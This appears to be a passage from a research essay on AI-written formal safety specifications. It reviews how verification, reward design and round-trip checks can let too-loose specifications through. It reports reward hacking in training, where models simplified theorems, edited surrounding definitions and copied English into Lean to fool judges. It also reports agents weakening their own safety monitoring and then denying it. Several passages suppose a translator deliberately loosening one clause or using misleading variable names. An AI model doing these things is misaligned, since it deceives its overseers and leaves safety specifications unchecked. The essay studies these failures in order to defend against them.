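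Suppose that 10 per cent of a translator's candidate specifications are too loose and always verify, while the other 90 per cent are faithful and verify 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 candidates, 10 loose ones and 18 faithful ones will verify, so loose ones will make up about 36 per cent of the verified candidates. Verification more than triples their share, even though the translator has no preference for loose rules.

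Passing verification multiplies the odds that a candidate is too loose by the ratio of the two success rates. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 5, so the new odds are 5 to 9. The table shows the result under other assumptions, still with loose candidates that always verify.

| Faithful candidates that verify | Loose share of verified candidates, if 10% of all candidates are loose | The same, if 1% are loose |
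|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row describes a system that does not meet the requirement. Such a system cannot be verified against a faithful specification, so any candidate specification that it passes is wrong, however careful the translator. If 10 per cent of candidates are loose, attempts are independent, and the translator keeps trying until the system passes, an unsafe system has a 65 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts and a 90 per cent chance within 22.

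Real loose specifications don't always verify. In the experiment with faulty C programs, 368 specifications accepted at least 60 per cent of the wrong outputs in testing but failed verification. If the hypothetical translator's loose candidates verified only half the time, they would make up 22 per cent of the verified candidates instead of 36 per cent.

The assumption that faithful specifications are hard to verify is realistic, at least for C programs. When the program was correct and the models were given both the program and the requirement, Wang and colleagues could verify 18.5 per cent of the specifications. The figure was 22.7 per cent when the models were given only the program, and 9.3 per cent when they were given the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs but not its code.

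One problem from the experiment shows why. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure, which is built by starting with one cell and repeatedly adding every neighbouring cell. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that followed this recursive definition, but the verifier's automatic tools could not complete the proof by induction. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. The formula is correct, but anyone who keeps whichever specification verifies would keep the copied one even if the formula were wrong.

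Passing verification in this experiment was still some evidence that a program was correct. When the program and requirement were both visible, 18.5 per cent of attempts on correct programs passed verification, compared with 6.8 per cent of attempts on faulty ones. If correct and faulty programs were equally common, about 27 per cent of the programs that passed would be faulty, which is far too many for a chemical plant's safety case.

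Feedback from a verifier can have a similar effect on a single candidate, because the translator keeps revising it until the proof succeeds. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a two-stage method. The model first works out what the requirement implies without seeing the program. It then refines the specification using feedback from the verifier, and a language-model judge can end the process even if verification fails. On faulty programs, refinement raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25 to 29 per cent. But GPT-5.5 produced fewer faithful specifications after refinement (251) than before (256), and the researchers suspect that continued repair can make a specification match the faulty program more closely.

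A second check helps less than one might expect if the translator can keep trying. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether formal statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, matched the original problems. On school-level problems, one such checker rejected 92 per cent of deliberately altered statements. For eight attempts, the paper gives 52 per cent, which is the chance of rejecting all eight if the checker's mistakes are independent. On undergraduate problems, the corresponding figures were 80 and 16 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore stopped using the checker to choose among candidates and checked only the first statement that compiled.

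The same problem affects some of the highest accuracy figures. Meituan's LongCat team (2026) reports in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that its model, when it could use checking tools, formalised between 97 and 100 per cent of the problems in seven mathematical benchmarks. An older specialised model formalised only 55 per cent on one of them. But each model had eight attempts per problem, and a language model judged whether the meaning was right. If the judge sometimes accepts a wrong statement, allowing more attempts makes it more likely that a problem is wrongly counted as formalised.

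### Training that rewards verification

Training affects which translations the model writes, before people select which ones to keep. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. If proofs score highly, a model that can influence the statement to be proved has an incentive to make it easier, as does the language model in Delgrange's design.

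*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that could encourage loose specifications. The models write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification earns 0.05 points if it is readable, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. The last 0.50 points depend on how many impossible outputs it rejects. A *vacuous specification*, which accepts every output, would therefore earn 0.50 points, while a serious attempt that failed verification would earn only 0.20. To remove this incentive, the researchers gave vacuous specifications a score of zero.

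Experiments on this kind of training have found that a model can exploit a weak specification, by finding an easy way to satisfy a rule that somebody else wrote, or weaken a specification, by changing the rule itself. These behaviours are easy to confuse, but only weakening is evidence about how a translator would behave. Exploitation shows what a system may do once it has a loose specification.

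Tan (2026) reports a clear case of exploitation in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs for specifications that it was not supposed to change. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, which looked like rapid progress, although the reward included partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. Tan then read the model's logged answers to five problems. In one, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model wrote a program that always returned zero. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

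Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan next used a language model's ratings of how faithful, revealing and difficult each problem was to filter a larger collection of Dafny problems from 2,334 to 1,149. In a new training run on these, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of that drop must be due to harder problems, since the filter also removed the easy ones.

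*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of models changing the statements they are asked to prove. The researchers trained a model to prove theorems in Lean. The model writes out the theorem along with its proof, so it can alter the theorem. Without a penalty for altering theorems, the share that the model altered in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 43 to 74 per cent in four training steps. The researchers found that it was simplifying the statements.

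The 74 per cent is a share of theorems, not proofs. If alterations were independent, a rate of about 8 per cent per proof would be enough to produce it. The per-proof rate is less alarming, but a translation pipeline that makes 16 attempts and keeps the one easiest to prove would be exposed to the full 74 per cent.

Wang and colleagues halved the reward for a proof with an altered statement rather than forbidding alterations, because a ban might have suppressed the useful ability to notice and correct mistakes. The share of altered theorems then stayed below 40 per cent throughout training, so the penalty stopped alterations from becoming more common but did not eliminate them. Penalising a translator would be harder, because its job is to change the statement, and the penalty would have to distinguish necessary changes from convenient ones.

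A model can also weaken a specification without changing its text. During the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, the software checked that the model had left the target theorem intact, but the model could edit the definitions and commands around it. Around the 80th training step, the rate of successful proofs rose sharply. The LongCat team found that the model was using these edits to cheat. Of 1,024 proofs by a model from this stage of training, 999 passed the original checks, but only 286 passed a stricter check that covered the surrounding text.

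That result is directly relevant to revised world models, where a rule copied word for word can become looser because a variable has been redefined, as with absolute and gauge pressure. Protecting the text of a specification is therefore useless unless someone also protects the definitions it depends on. Many of those definitions are new in a revised world model, and the translator may have written them.

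After repairing the reward, the LongCat team resumed training from the 80th step. The new model produced fewer false proofs and got 499 of 1,024 proofs past the stricter check, up from 286. However, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the original checks failed the stricter one.

Training pushes a model towards whatever passes the check most easily, which is not always a looser statement. When Huang, Jin and colleagues rewarded their FormaRL model only for statements that compiled, it learned to answer a mathematical problem with the statement "False". All of its statements in the test compiled, but none matched the original problem. "False" is the opposite of a loose statement because it is impossible to prove. The experiment did not reward proofs, and if it had, "True" would have been the obvious choice.

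The same method worked well when it rewarded both compiling and matching the original meaning. Training on only 859 problems raised another model's accuracy on undergraduate problems from 4 to 26 per cent. To check whether the model had just learned to fool the language model that judged meaning, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 of its statements by hand. They accepted 39 per cent, while a language-model judge accepted 50 per cent. The judge was too lenient by about the same margin with a model that hadn't had this training, so the training had not visibly taught the model to fool the judge.

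### Rewards and tests that discourage loose specifications

SpecRL has the most direct remedy for weak specifications. Its designers ran each program on various inputs, changed the outputs to ones the program could not produce, and rewarded specifications for rejecting them. After training, the largest model's specifications rejected an average of 24 per cent of the impossible outputs, up from 18 per cent, and the share of specifications that verified almost doubled, to 10 per cent. When the researchers trained a smaller model without this part of the reward, its specifications rejected fewer impossible outputs. They did not separately test the effect of giving vacuous specifications a score of zero.

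These gains start from a low level, and the trained model's specifications still let through about three-quarters of the impossible outputs. The reward also measures how well a specification fits the program, not whether the program does what anyone wanted, so a specification that exactly describes a fault in the program earns the full reward. Training a translator this way on existing controllers would therefore reward it for writing candidate C when a controller regulates only the first compartment.

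Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) built a different safeguard into *AlphaVerus*, a system that translates verified programs from Dafny into Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. Because the system learns from its own successful translations, a loose specification in one could make later translations worse. One step therefore searches for a trivial program, one that does no useful work, that satisfies the translated specification. If it finds one, the specification is probably too weak.

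This test needs some adjusting for safety specifications. Doing nothing is plainly wrong for a sorting program but may be perfectly safe for a pump controller, so even candidate A should accept a controller that does nothing. The search would have to look for harmful controllers instead of trivial ones. For candidate C, an obvious example is a controller that keeps the first compartment empty and pumps the second up to 20 bar. The difficulty is that someone must recognise the example as harmful without relying on the translated specification.

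Penalties for vacuous rules have a related weakness. Candidate C rejects 210 of the 441 states in the tank model, so it is not vacuous, but it fails to reject another 110 that it should. A translator penalized for trivial specifications could learn to write ones that look demanding but omit the clause that is hard to satisfy.

### Deliberate choice

A translator with goals of its own could loosen a specification because it expects to benefit from the extra freedom. Unlike a trained habit, this would involve some understanding of what the specification permits and how people will check it. The translator would have no reason to write anything as conspicuous as "True". In a specification with 1,000 clauses, it could loosen only the one that blocks its goals, translate the other 999 perfectly, and score 99.9 per cent when a reviewer measures accuracy clause by clause.

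Average error rates are therefore of little use against deliberate loosening. They measure how often a translator fails when it doesn't matter which failure occurs, but a translator that deliberately loosens specifications chooses where to do so. It could also translate accurately in every test and wait for a revision that matters.

Assessments from 2026 do not justify assuming that frontier models would never do this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It did not think it could confidently rule out misalignment from Anthropic's evidence. In the same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken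 their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these assessments involved translating a specification, but the OpenAI cases resemble a translator's situation quite closely because an agent with a legitimate task could also change a constraint on itself. They also show how hard it is to tell the routes apart afterwards. If a translator hands over candidate C, the formula p1 ≤ 10 is the same whether the cause was a misunderstanding, a lucky draw among many candidates, a habit from training or a plan to use the second compartment.

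## Round-trip checks

Two kinds of round-trip check can test whether the new specification means what the old one meant. A *formal round trip* restricts the new specification to states that come from the old model and compares it with the old specification on those states. In a *language round trip*, a language model describes the new specification in plain words, and a judge, usually another language model, compares the description with the requirement.

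### Back to the old model

A formal round trip needs a function e that sends each old state to the new state describing the same situation. The new specification P′ passes if it gives the old answer on all of these states:

P′(e(s)) = P(s) for every old state s

In the tank example, e(p) = (p, p), because the old model had one pressure for the whole tank. Candidate A limits the larger of the two pressures, B limits their average, and C limits the pressure in the first compartment. When both pressures equal p, each candidate reduces to "p is at most 10" and passes.

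The check covers only 21 of the 441 states. Even an absurd candidate such as "p1 is at most 10, or p1 and p2 differ" passes, although it accepts 431 states, including 310 of the 320 in which a wall may burst. All 2⁴²⁰ of Armstrong's possible refactorings pass. A better solver would not help, because the old specification contains no information about the other 420 states.

Formal round trips work much better when a revision redefines a variable. In the example where p changes from absolute to gauge pressure, e subtracts 1 bar. The old rule rejects a state of 11 bar, but that state becomes 10 bar in the new model, and the word-for-word copy of the rule accepts it. The copy therefore fails the check.

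Round-trip checks also work well when a revision merges variables, because every old state has a counterpart in the new model. Suppose the engineers replace p1 and p2 with their average, and the translator proposes a limit of 10 bar on the average. The check finds 110 old states that the new limit allows but specification A forbids. Since no limit on the average matches A exactly, the check has to accept stricter translations, such as a limit of 5 bar, which allows 66 of the 121 states that A allows and no others.

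All of this depends on e. A translator that supplies e itself could choose one that leaves the numbers unchanged when p becomes gauge pressure, and the copied rule would then pass the round-trip check.

### Back to plain language

A language round trip can catch more, because the requirement may cover situations that the old model left out. Suppose the requirement is "keep the pressure in the tank at or below 10 bar, so that the wall does not burst".

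| Candidate | An accurate description | What the judge has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither compartment is above 10 bar | – |
| B | The average pressure of the two compartments is at most 10 bar | One compartment can be far above the average |
| C | The pressure in the first compartment is at most 10 bar | Nothing limits the second compartment |

C is the easiest to catch because its description mentions only one compartment. The judge can catch B only if the describer writes "average" rather than something like "the overall pressure in the tank", and the judge knows that each part of the wall bears the pressure next to it. If the requirement did not mention bursting, the judge would have little reason to prefer A to B, because people wrote the requirement before they knew that the tank could have two pressures.

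*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) tested an early version of this check on 60 textbook programs in Dafny, each with a formal specification and a plain-English description. The six checks included running Dafny's verifier on the code and specification, and having GPT-4 try to rebuild each of the three parts from the others. In one check, GPT-4 described the specification without seeing the original description, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the two descriptions matched.

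That check accepted all 60 correct programs, but it rejected only 24 of 60 versions with a weakened specification. When Sun and colleagues ran it ten times and counted any match as a pass, it rejected only 13 of them. They found that GPT-4 often failed to notice when one description left out something in the other. This is a serious weakness, because a loose specification usually differs from a faithful one by leaving something out.

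Checking in the opposite direction worked better. GPT-4 wrote a fresh specification from the English description, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the one under test. This check rejected all 60 weakened specifications, but also rejected 9 of the 60 correct ones when run once. No faulty program passed all six checks. However, Sun and colleagues chose programs whose descriptions determine a unique output for every input. The tank requirement does not determine what to do about two different pressures, so a fresh specification written from it might itself be B.

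### Round trips against a direct judge

A simpler method than a round trip is to show a judge the requirement and the formal specification together and ask whether they match. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a round trip works better.

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared the round trip with a direct judge on Lean statements that language models had written for problems from China's university entrance exam. DeepSeek-V3 did all the describing and judging, and people supplied the correct labels. The round trip scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the direct judge scored 0.85.

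The round trip may have an advantage that those scores don't show. It had 93 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall, while the direct judge had 73 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages count, but precision most likely means the share of accepted statements that were faithful. In that case, 7 per cent of the statements that passed the round trip were wrong, against 27 per cent for the direct judge. The round trip scored worse overall because it rejected half of the faithful statements. Rejecting a good translation of a safety specification wastes effort, but that may matter less than the danger of accepting a loose one.

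*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents a more elaborate method, Monty, which turns English statements about Java programs into formal assertions. A language model proposes five candidates. Another model call describes each candidate in English, and a judge checks whether every substantive clause of the original appears in the description and vice versa. The judge gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty discards candidates that average below 0.6 over eight repetitions. Monty also tests each candidate against the code, because a candidate can faithfully translate a statement that is false of the program.

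On the main set of 416 tasks, the model Qwen2.5-Coder got 75.0 per cent right on its first attempt. With Monty, 91.6 per cent of the answers it returned were right. But the share of all tasks it got right rose only to 75.7 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer. Declining is still useful for safety, because people can take over those tasks.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well different checks ranked candidates, by estimating the chance that a check would score a random correct candidate above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A direct judge achieved 62.2 per cent and a plain round trip 61.0 per cent. Monty's comparison by clauses achieved 65.9 per cent when the judge also received context such as method signatures and documentation, but only 61.8 per cent without it. Monty's advantage therefore depended on telling the judge what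 the terms meant.

### claimcheck

The largest comparison of the two methods favours round trips. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal specification or theorem statement. The set includes 362 Dafny contracts, 1,296 Lean statements, and statements in two other languages for machine-checked proofs, Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The two sides do not match in 1,380 of the pairs.

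Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by taking a correct pair and changing the meaning of one side. A judge can then do well by noticing signs of editing instead of comparing meanings. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also made 1,029 control edits that preserve the meaning, such as adding "and true" to a statement or merging two clauses into one. They showed that these edits were harmless using a proof for each case in Dafny and Lean, and a general logical argument for each type of edit in Isabelle and Rocq.

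The claimcheck tool uses two model calls, a describer and a judge. The describer receives the formal specification and any context needed to read it, but not the requirement, and describes the specification in plain language. The judge then compares that description with the requirement, without access to the specification. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification selects everything except the last element. The describer wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge identified the contradiction.

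The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the describer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the method accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs it rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call to the judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call, with a list of harmless edits and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
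| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The gain from claimcheck over a plain single call was 8.2 to 9.8 points, but claimcheck's prompts included a list of harmless edits and common errors. A single call with the same list closed about half of the gap, leaving a gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Three further experiments tested what caused the improvement. In the version whose judge also sees the specification, removing the description step lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Withholding some types of harmless edit from the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list was not simply revealing the answers. Showing the requirement to the describer lowered the overall score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but it lowered the share of mismatched pairs that claimcheck rejected by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This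 suggests that a describer that has seen the requirement tends to describe the intended meaning of the specification instead of its actual meaning. Hiding the requirement from the describer therefore helps most with mismatched pairs, which matter most for safety.

Most of claimcheck's advantage over the single call with the list came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, it accepted about 87 per cent of faithful statements, compared with about 70 per cent for the single call. But it rejected only 88.4 per cent of mismatched statements, compared with 95.9 per cent, so it let through nearly three times as many. It also let through slightly more in Isabelle and Rocq, and caught more only in Dafny, where it rejected 94.5 per cent compared with 92.3. Someone who cared only about catching loose specifications would choose the single call for Lean, despite its lower overall score.

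Stronger judges gained less from the round trip. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in the version where the judge also sees the specification. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest of the three in most languages, gained up to 27.5 points over a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a plain single call. The round trip added 0.6 to 3.9 points, which put its score within a point of what it got in a single call with the list. In three of the four languages, a plain call to Gemini scored higher than the complete claimcheck pipeline with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For short specifications, a better judge may help more than a round trip.

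### Formalising twice

A language round trip ends by comparing two English texts, and no program can prove whether they mean the same thing. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a third translation. A language model turns a rule into logic, describes the result in English, and then turns the description back into logic. A solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model diagnoses which of the three translations went wrong, repairs it and redoes the later steps, for up to three rounds.

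They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and the set of rules, 45 to 67 per cent of the rules passed the solver's test before any repair, and 79 to 86 per cent passed after repair. When Claude took over only the task of diagnosing GPT-5.2's errors, GPT-5.2's pass rate after repair rose from 83 to 91 per cent on traffic rules and from 79 to 95 per cent on wildlife rules.

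Passing the solver's test was some evidence of a faithful translation. A separate model compared each original rule with its English description, and classed the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed as for rules that passed. It still classed about 16 per cent of the passing rules this way. In a small human check, one of the paper's authors judged 13 of 14 passing translations faithful, but also 8 of 11 failing ones, so many failures were false alarms.

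The results show no sign that repeated repair favoured translations that were consistent but wrong, as repeated verification favours loose ones. About 15 per cent of the rules that passed had an unrelated or contradictory description, both before and after repair. But nothing in the setup would have made the repair model more likely to produce one kind of error than another.

This test can't catch some errors. In the tank example, suppose the first translation produces B. An accurate describer writes that the average pressure is at most 10 bar, and the next translation turns this into the formula for B again. The solver correctly reports that the two formulas are equivalent. The test doesn't use the original requirement after the first step, so a clear description of a wrong specification helps it pass. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first translation drops a condition,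 the description and the second formal version will omit it too.

The test is more useful for finding gaps in the formal vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix, and some of these needed a concept the vocabulary lacked. The two formal versions of each such rule used different substitutes for the missing concept and disagreed. In a revised world model, a similar disagreement could show that an old concept has no clear successor.

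### When the translator gains from passing

None of these experiments tested the check against a translator trying to loosen the specification. The simplest way for such a translator to cheat would be to write C and then describe it, falsely, as "the tank stays at or below 10 bar". Having a separate model write the description prevents this deception, provided that model does not cooperate with the translator, but it does not prevent a misunderstanding that both models share.

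Using the same model to describe and judge seems to matter less. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini for both roles, scores changed by at most 1.1 points. But Gemini had not written the specifications, so the result shows little about a model describing its own work.

A translator can also influence an independent describer through the text of the specification. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a small model to translate mathematical problems into Lean. A second model translated the Lean back into English, and the first was rewarded for how similar this English was to the original problem. The second model did not change during training and never saw the original problem.

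Training raised the average similarity from 0.51 to 0.67 on problems from the same collection. But in some cases the translator wrote Lean that closely resembled ordinary English, and the describer repeated the original problem word for word. The translator then received full reward no matter how bad the Lean was. Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking but does not report how often it happened. On a different set of competition problems, similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.56, which Shebzukhov considers the more trustworthy result. Similarity was the only measure of meaning, so neither figure shows how many more statements were correct.

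The same trick can fool a direct judge. When Huang and colleagues removed the compiler check from FormaRL's reward, their model learned to copy sentences from the original problem into its answer. Requiring a specification to compile prevents the crudest copying, but a specification can still compile with any text in its comments. FormaRL therefore removes comments before passing a statement to the judge.

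Misleading variable names are harder to deal with. Suppose the translator writes C but calls the variable for the first compartment `tank_pressure`. A blind describer will naturally write that the tank pressure is at most 10 bar, which matches the requirement. If anything, blinding makes this worse, because the describer has only the names to go on. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code from a function's specification, they called the function "foo" so that its name would not reveal its purpose. With neutral names in the tank specification, the describer could report only that some number is at most 10. People would have to supply a glossary of what each variable measures, because they could not rely on the translator to write it.

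An earlier version of claimcheck's prompts included an identifier for each pair, and some identifiers showed whether the pair contained a harmless edit. Amster and colleagues overlooked this at first, then removed the identifiers and discarded the earlier results.

A definition can also make a specification too loose. Suppose the specification is "P(tank) is at most 10", and a separate file defines P as the average of the two pressures. A describer who reads only the first line can't report that P is an average. One of Monty's examples shows how an accurate description can miss such a difference. Two candidate assertions required a stored element to equal the inserted one, but one used a form of equality that fails when the element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The judge gave both candidates a perfect score, and the problem appeared only when they were run as code.

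The remedy is to replace each defined term with its definition until only trusted variables remain. Amster and colleagues did this with constants in the mathematical problems, because a statement about an unexplained constant can look empty. But their Dafny programs have no helper functions to expand, and Sun and colleagues excluded 15 of the 50 programs in an outside collection because they needed such helpers. The tests therefore provide little evidence about specifications built from many layers of definitions, which a large world model would probably need.

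Expanding definitions also makes a specification longer. A complete description of 1,000 clauses might be as hard to check as the clauses themselves, and a summary might omit the clause that was loosened. Describing each clause separately avoids the need for a summary but can miss how clauses interact. For example, a specification could contain both limits in candidate A and add an exception for maintenance, while another clause defines the plant as always under maintenance. Each description would seem reasonable on its own, but the limits would never apply.

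Yu and colleagues found that two trained translators sometimes moved a problem's conclusion into its assumptions, leaving only "True" to be proved. These statements contained all the right parts but were vacuous as a whole, and some passed a judge that rated the conditions and conclusions one by one. They had trained one of the translators with rewards for passing a compiler and a language-model judge, and in one version they also trained it to prefer statements that a prover could prove. They don't say how often the problem occurred or whether this training caused it, but one would expect it from a translator that benefits from easy proofs. Blinding the describer or using a separate one would not fix the problem, because the judge has to consider what the whole statement guarantees.

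The benchmarks also contain few errors of the kind such a translator would choose. In claimcheck's collection, only 152 of the 1,380 mismatched pairs were loosened deliberately: 60 weakened Dafny contracts and 92 statements in which "for all" became "there exists". Others may be looser by chance. Negations of the original make up 92 per cent of the mismatched statements in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq. Amster and colleagues describe negation as the easiest error to catch, and Candidate B contains no error that obvious.

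Repeated attempts weaken a round-trip check, just as they weaken verification. The complete claimcheck pipeline accepted 11.6 per cent of the mismatched Lean statements. At that rate, there would be a 71 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent loose candidates would pass. Limiting the number of submissions would not help if the translator could run the same describer and judge in private and submit only a candidate that had passed.

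## Shared scenario libraries

People can also compare the old and new specifications by running both on a scenario library, a set of concrete cases labelled acceptable or unacceptable. If the two classify a case differently, people can see the difference without reading a formula or trusting anyone's description of it. The comparison covers only the cases in the library, so its value depends on where the cases and their labels come from.

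### Building and running a library

People first collect cases and label them. Someone then expresses each case in the variables of both the old model and the new one. A program evaluates the original specification on the old model's version of the case and the translated specification on the new model's version. People investigate if the two results differ or if either doesn't match the label.

In the tank example, one case might be a pump fault that leaves the whole tank at 12 bar. The old model represents this as p = 12 and the new one as (12, 12). The case is labelled "unacceptable". The old rule rejects it, and so do A, which limits the larger pressure, B, which limits the average, and C, which limits the pressure in the first compartment.

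A disagreement can have causes other than an inaccurate translation. If the old specification matches the label and the new one doesn't, the translation is the most likely cause, but a mistake in re-expressing the case would produce the same result. If both specifications contradict the label, either the label is wrong or the people who wrote the old specification misstated the requirement. The old model can't accurately represent some cases, such as 5 bar in one compartment and 15 in the other, so only the label can show that the new specification is wrong about them.

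The easiest way to get labels is from the old specification, since a program can use it to label any number of old states. But a library labeled this way contains no information beyond the old specification, and running it amounts to a formal round trip on a sample of states. Labels from engineers who know the requirement, or from pressure tests and accident records, can expose faults that the two specifications share.

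If the translator re-expresses the old cases as well as the rules, it can make the same mistake in both, and the cases may not expose it. Suppose p changes from absolute to gauge pressure. An unacceptable case at 11 bar absolute should become 10 bar gauge, which a rule copied word for word wrongly accepts. But if the translator also copies the case unchanged, as 11 bar gauge, the copied rule rejects it and appears to be right. This can happen without deceit, because one misunderstanding produces both errors. A deceptive translator could hide the looseness of B by recording an accident at 5 and 15 bar as (15, 15), which B rejects.

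*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) faced a similar problem in converting programming-contest tests from text into typed values. An AI agent wrote one program to convert the tests and another to convert them back, and the researchers accepted the pair only if every test came back unchanged. This check catches lost information, since if the first program kept only the average of two pressures, the second could not recover 5 and 15. It does not catch a misreading, because copying 11 bar absolute as 11 bar gauge and then copying it back reproduces the original. It is safer to store each case in a form that belongs to neither model, such as instrument readings and what happened to the wall, and to have someone other than the translator convert it.

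The translator should not invent the cases either. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests for faulty programs. When the models wrote tests after the faulty code, the tests caught about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent when they wrote tests without it. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help. Both figures are low partly because the researchers kept only hard-to-detect faults, but the models had no incentive to miss them.

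### How many cases it takes

A library inherited from the old tank model contains only cases with equal pressures. A, B and C agree on all of those cases, so the library can't distinguish between them, however many cases it contains.

Fresh cases from the new model are much more likely to reveal the difference between A and B. The two disagree on 110 of the 441 states, so a random state separates them with probability about 0.25. The probability that ten random cases all miss the difference is (1 − 110/441)¹⁰, or about 0.06. In general, if two specifications disagree on a fraction d of the states, n random cases all miss the difference with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to B and to a rule in a larger model that is too loose in only one state in 10,000.

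| Library | Chance that B passes | Chance that the rule with one loose state in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited cases, any number | 100% | 100%, if the old model can't represent the loose state |
| 10 fresh random cases | 6% | 99.9% |
| 20 fresh random cases | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 fresh random cases | Practically zero | 37% |
| 30,000 fresh random cases | Practically zero | 5% |

These figures assume correct labels and states drawn with equal probability. Libraries built from operating records are less varied. If operators nearly always leave the partition open, most records will show equal pressures, and even a large library may contain very few useful cases. The AI system that runs the pumps may also enter the one loose state far more often than that state would come up in random sampling.

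Labelling 30,000 cases would take people a long time. Given two candidate specifications, a program can run both on millions of unlabelled states and send people only the states where the results differ.

### Searching for a disagreement

A solver can look for a disagreement directly. To find out whether B accepts anything that A rejects, it looks for pressures that satisfy both of these conditions:

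max(p1, p2) > 10 and (p1 + p2) / 2 ≤ 10

It might return (0, 11). If no such state exists, a complete solver can prove it. The rarity of the difference matters much less than in sampling because the solver works on the formulas. However, large formulas may take too long to solve.

The same approach works for rules about sequences of events. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure that first tests two rules on a pool of short sequences. If the rules agree on all of them, the procedure can turn each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it. It then combines the two automata into one that accepts exactly the sequences on which the rules disagree, and either returns one of these sequences or establishes that there are none.

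A few well-chosen cases can distinguish several candidates. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5.2 to formalise the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues. It produced six versions with different meanings, because "colleague" might mean, for example, someone who teaches the same course or works on the same project. Three cases were enough to give each version a unique pattern of acceptances and rejections. In general, N candidates need at least log₂ N cases and never more than N − 1. For A, B and C, two are enough: A rejects both (5, 15) and (15, 5), B accepts both, and C accepts only (5, 15).

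Cunha and Macedo's fastest method found a complete set of cases for each of 228 test problems in less than half a second, though not always the smallest set. The solver searched only models up to a fixed size, so it could not distinguish candidates that differ only in larger models.

Choosing among candidates works only if one of them is right. Suppose the translator supplies B and C but not A. The solver might return (15, 5), which B accepts and C rejects. People label it unacceptable, which eliminates B and leaves C. If the solver returns (5, 20) instead, they eliminate C and keep B. In both cases, the remaining specification is too loose even though it matches every label. The state (5, 15) would show that both candidates are wrong, but the solver never returns it because it returns only states on which B and C disagree.

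Someone other than the translator therefore has to supply a strict rival specification, though it need not be a good one. A rule that accepts only equal pressures of at most 10 bar would be useless for running the plant, but B and this rule classify 220 states differently, and half of those states are dangerous. If people label ten of these states, chosen at random, they have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing no dangerous state, compared with 6 per cent for ten random states from the whole model.

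*DafnyCert* (2026) searches for a rival program. It alters a verified Dafny program until it finds a version that still meets the specification but gives a different output for some input, which proves that the specification does not determine the output. A safety specification is supposed to permit many controllers, so the same result would not prove that a tank specification was too loose. The search could still produce useful cases for people to label, such as a controller that satisfies C while filling the second compartment to 20 bar.

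### Tests as judges of AI-written specifications

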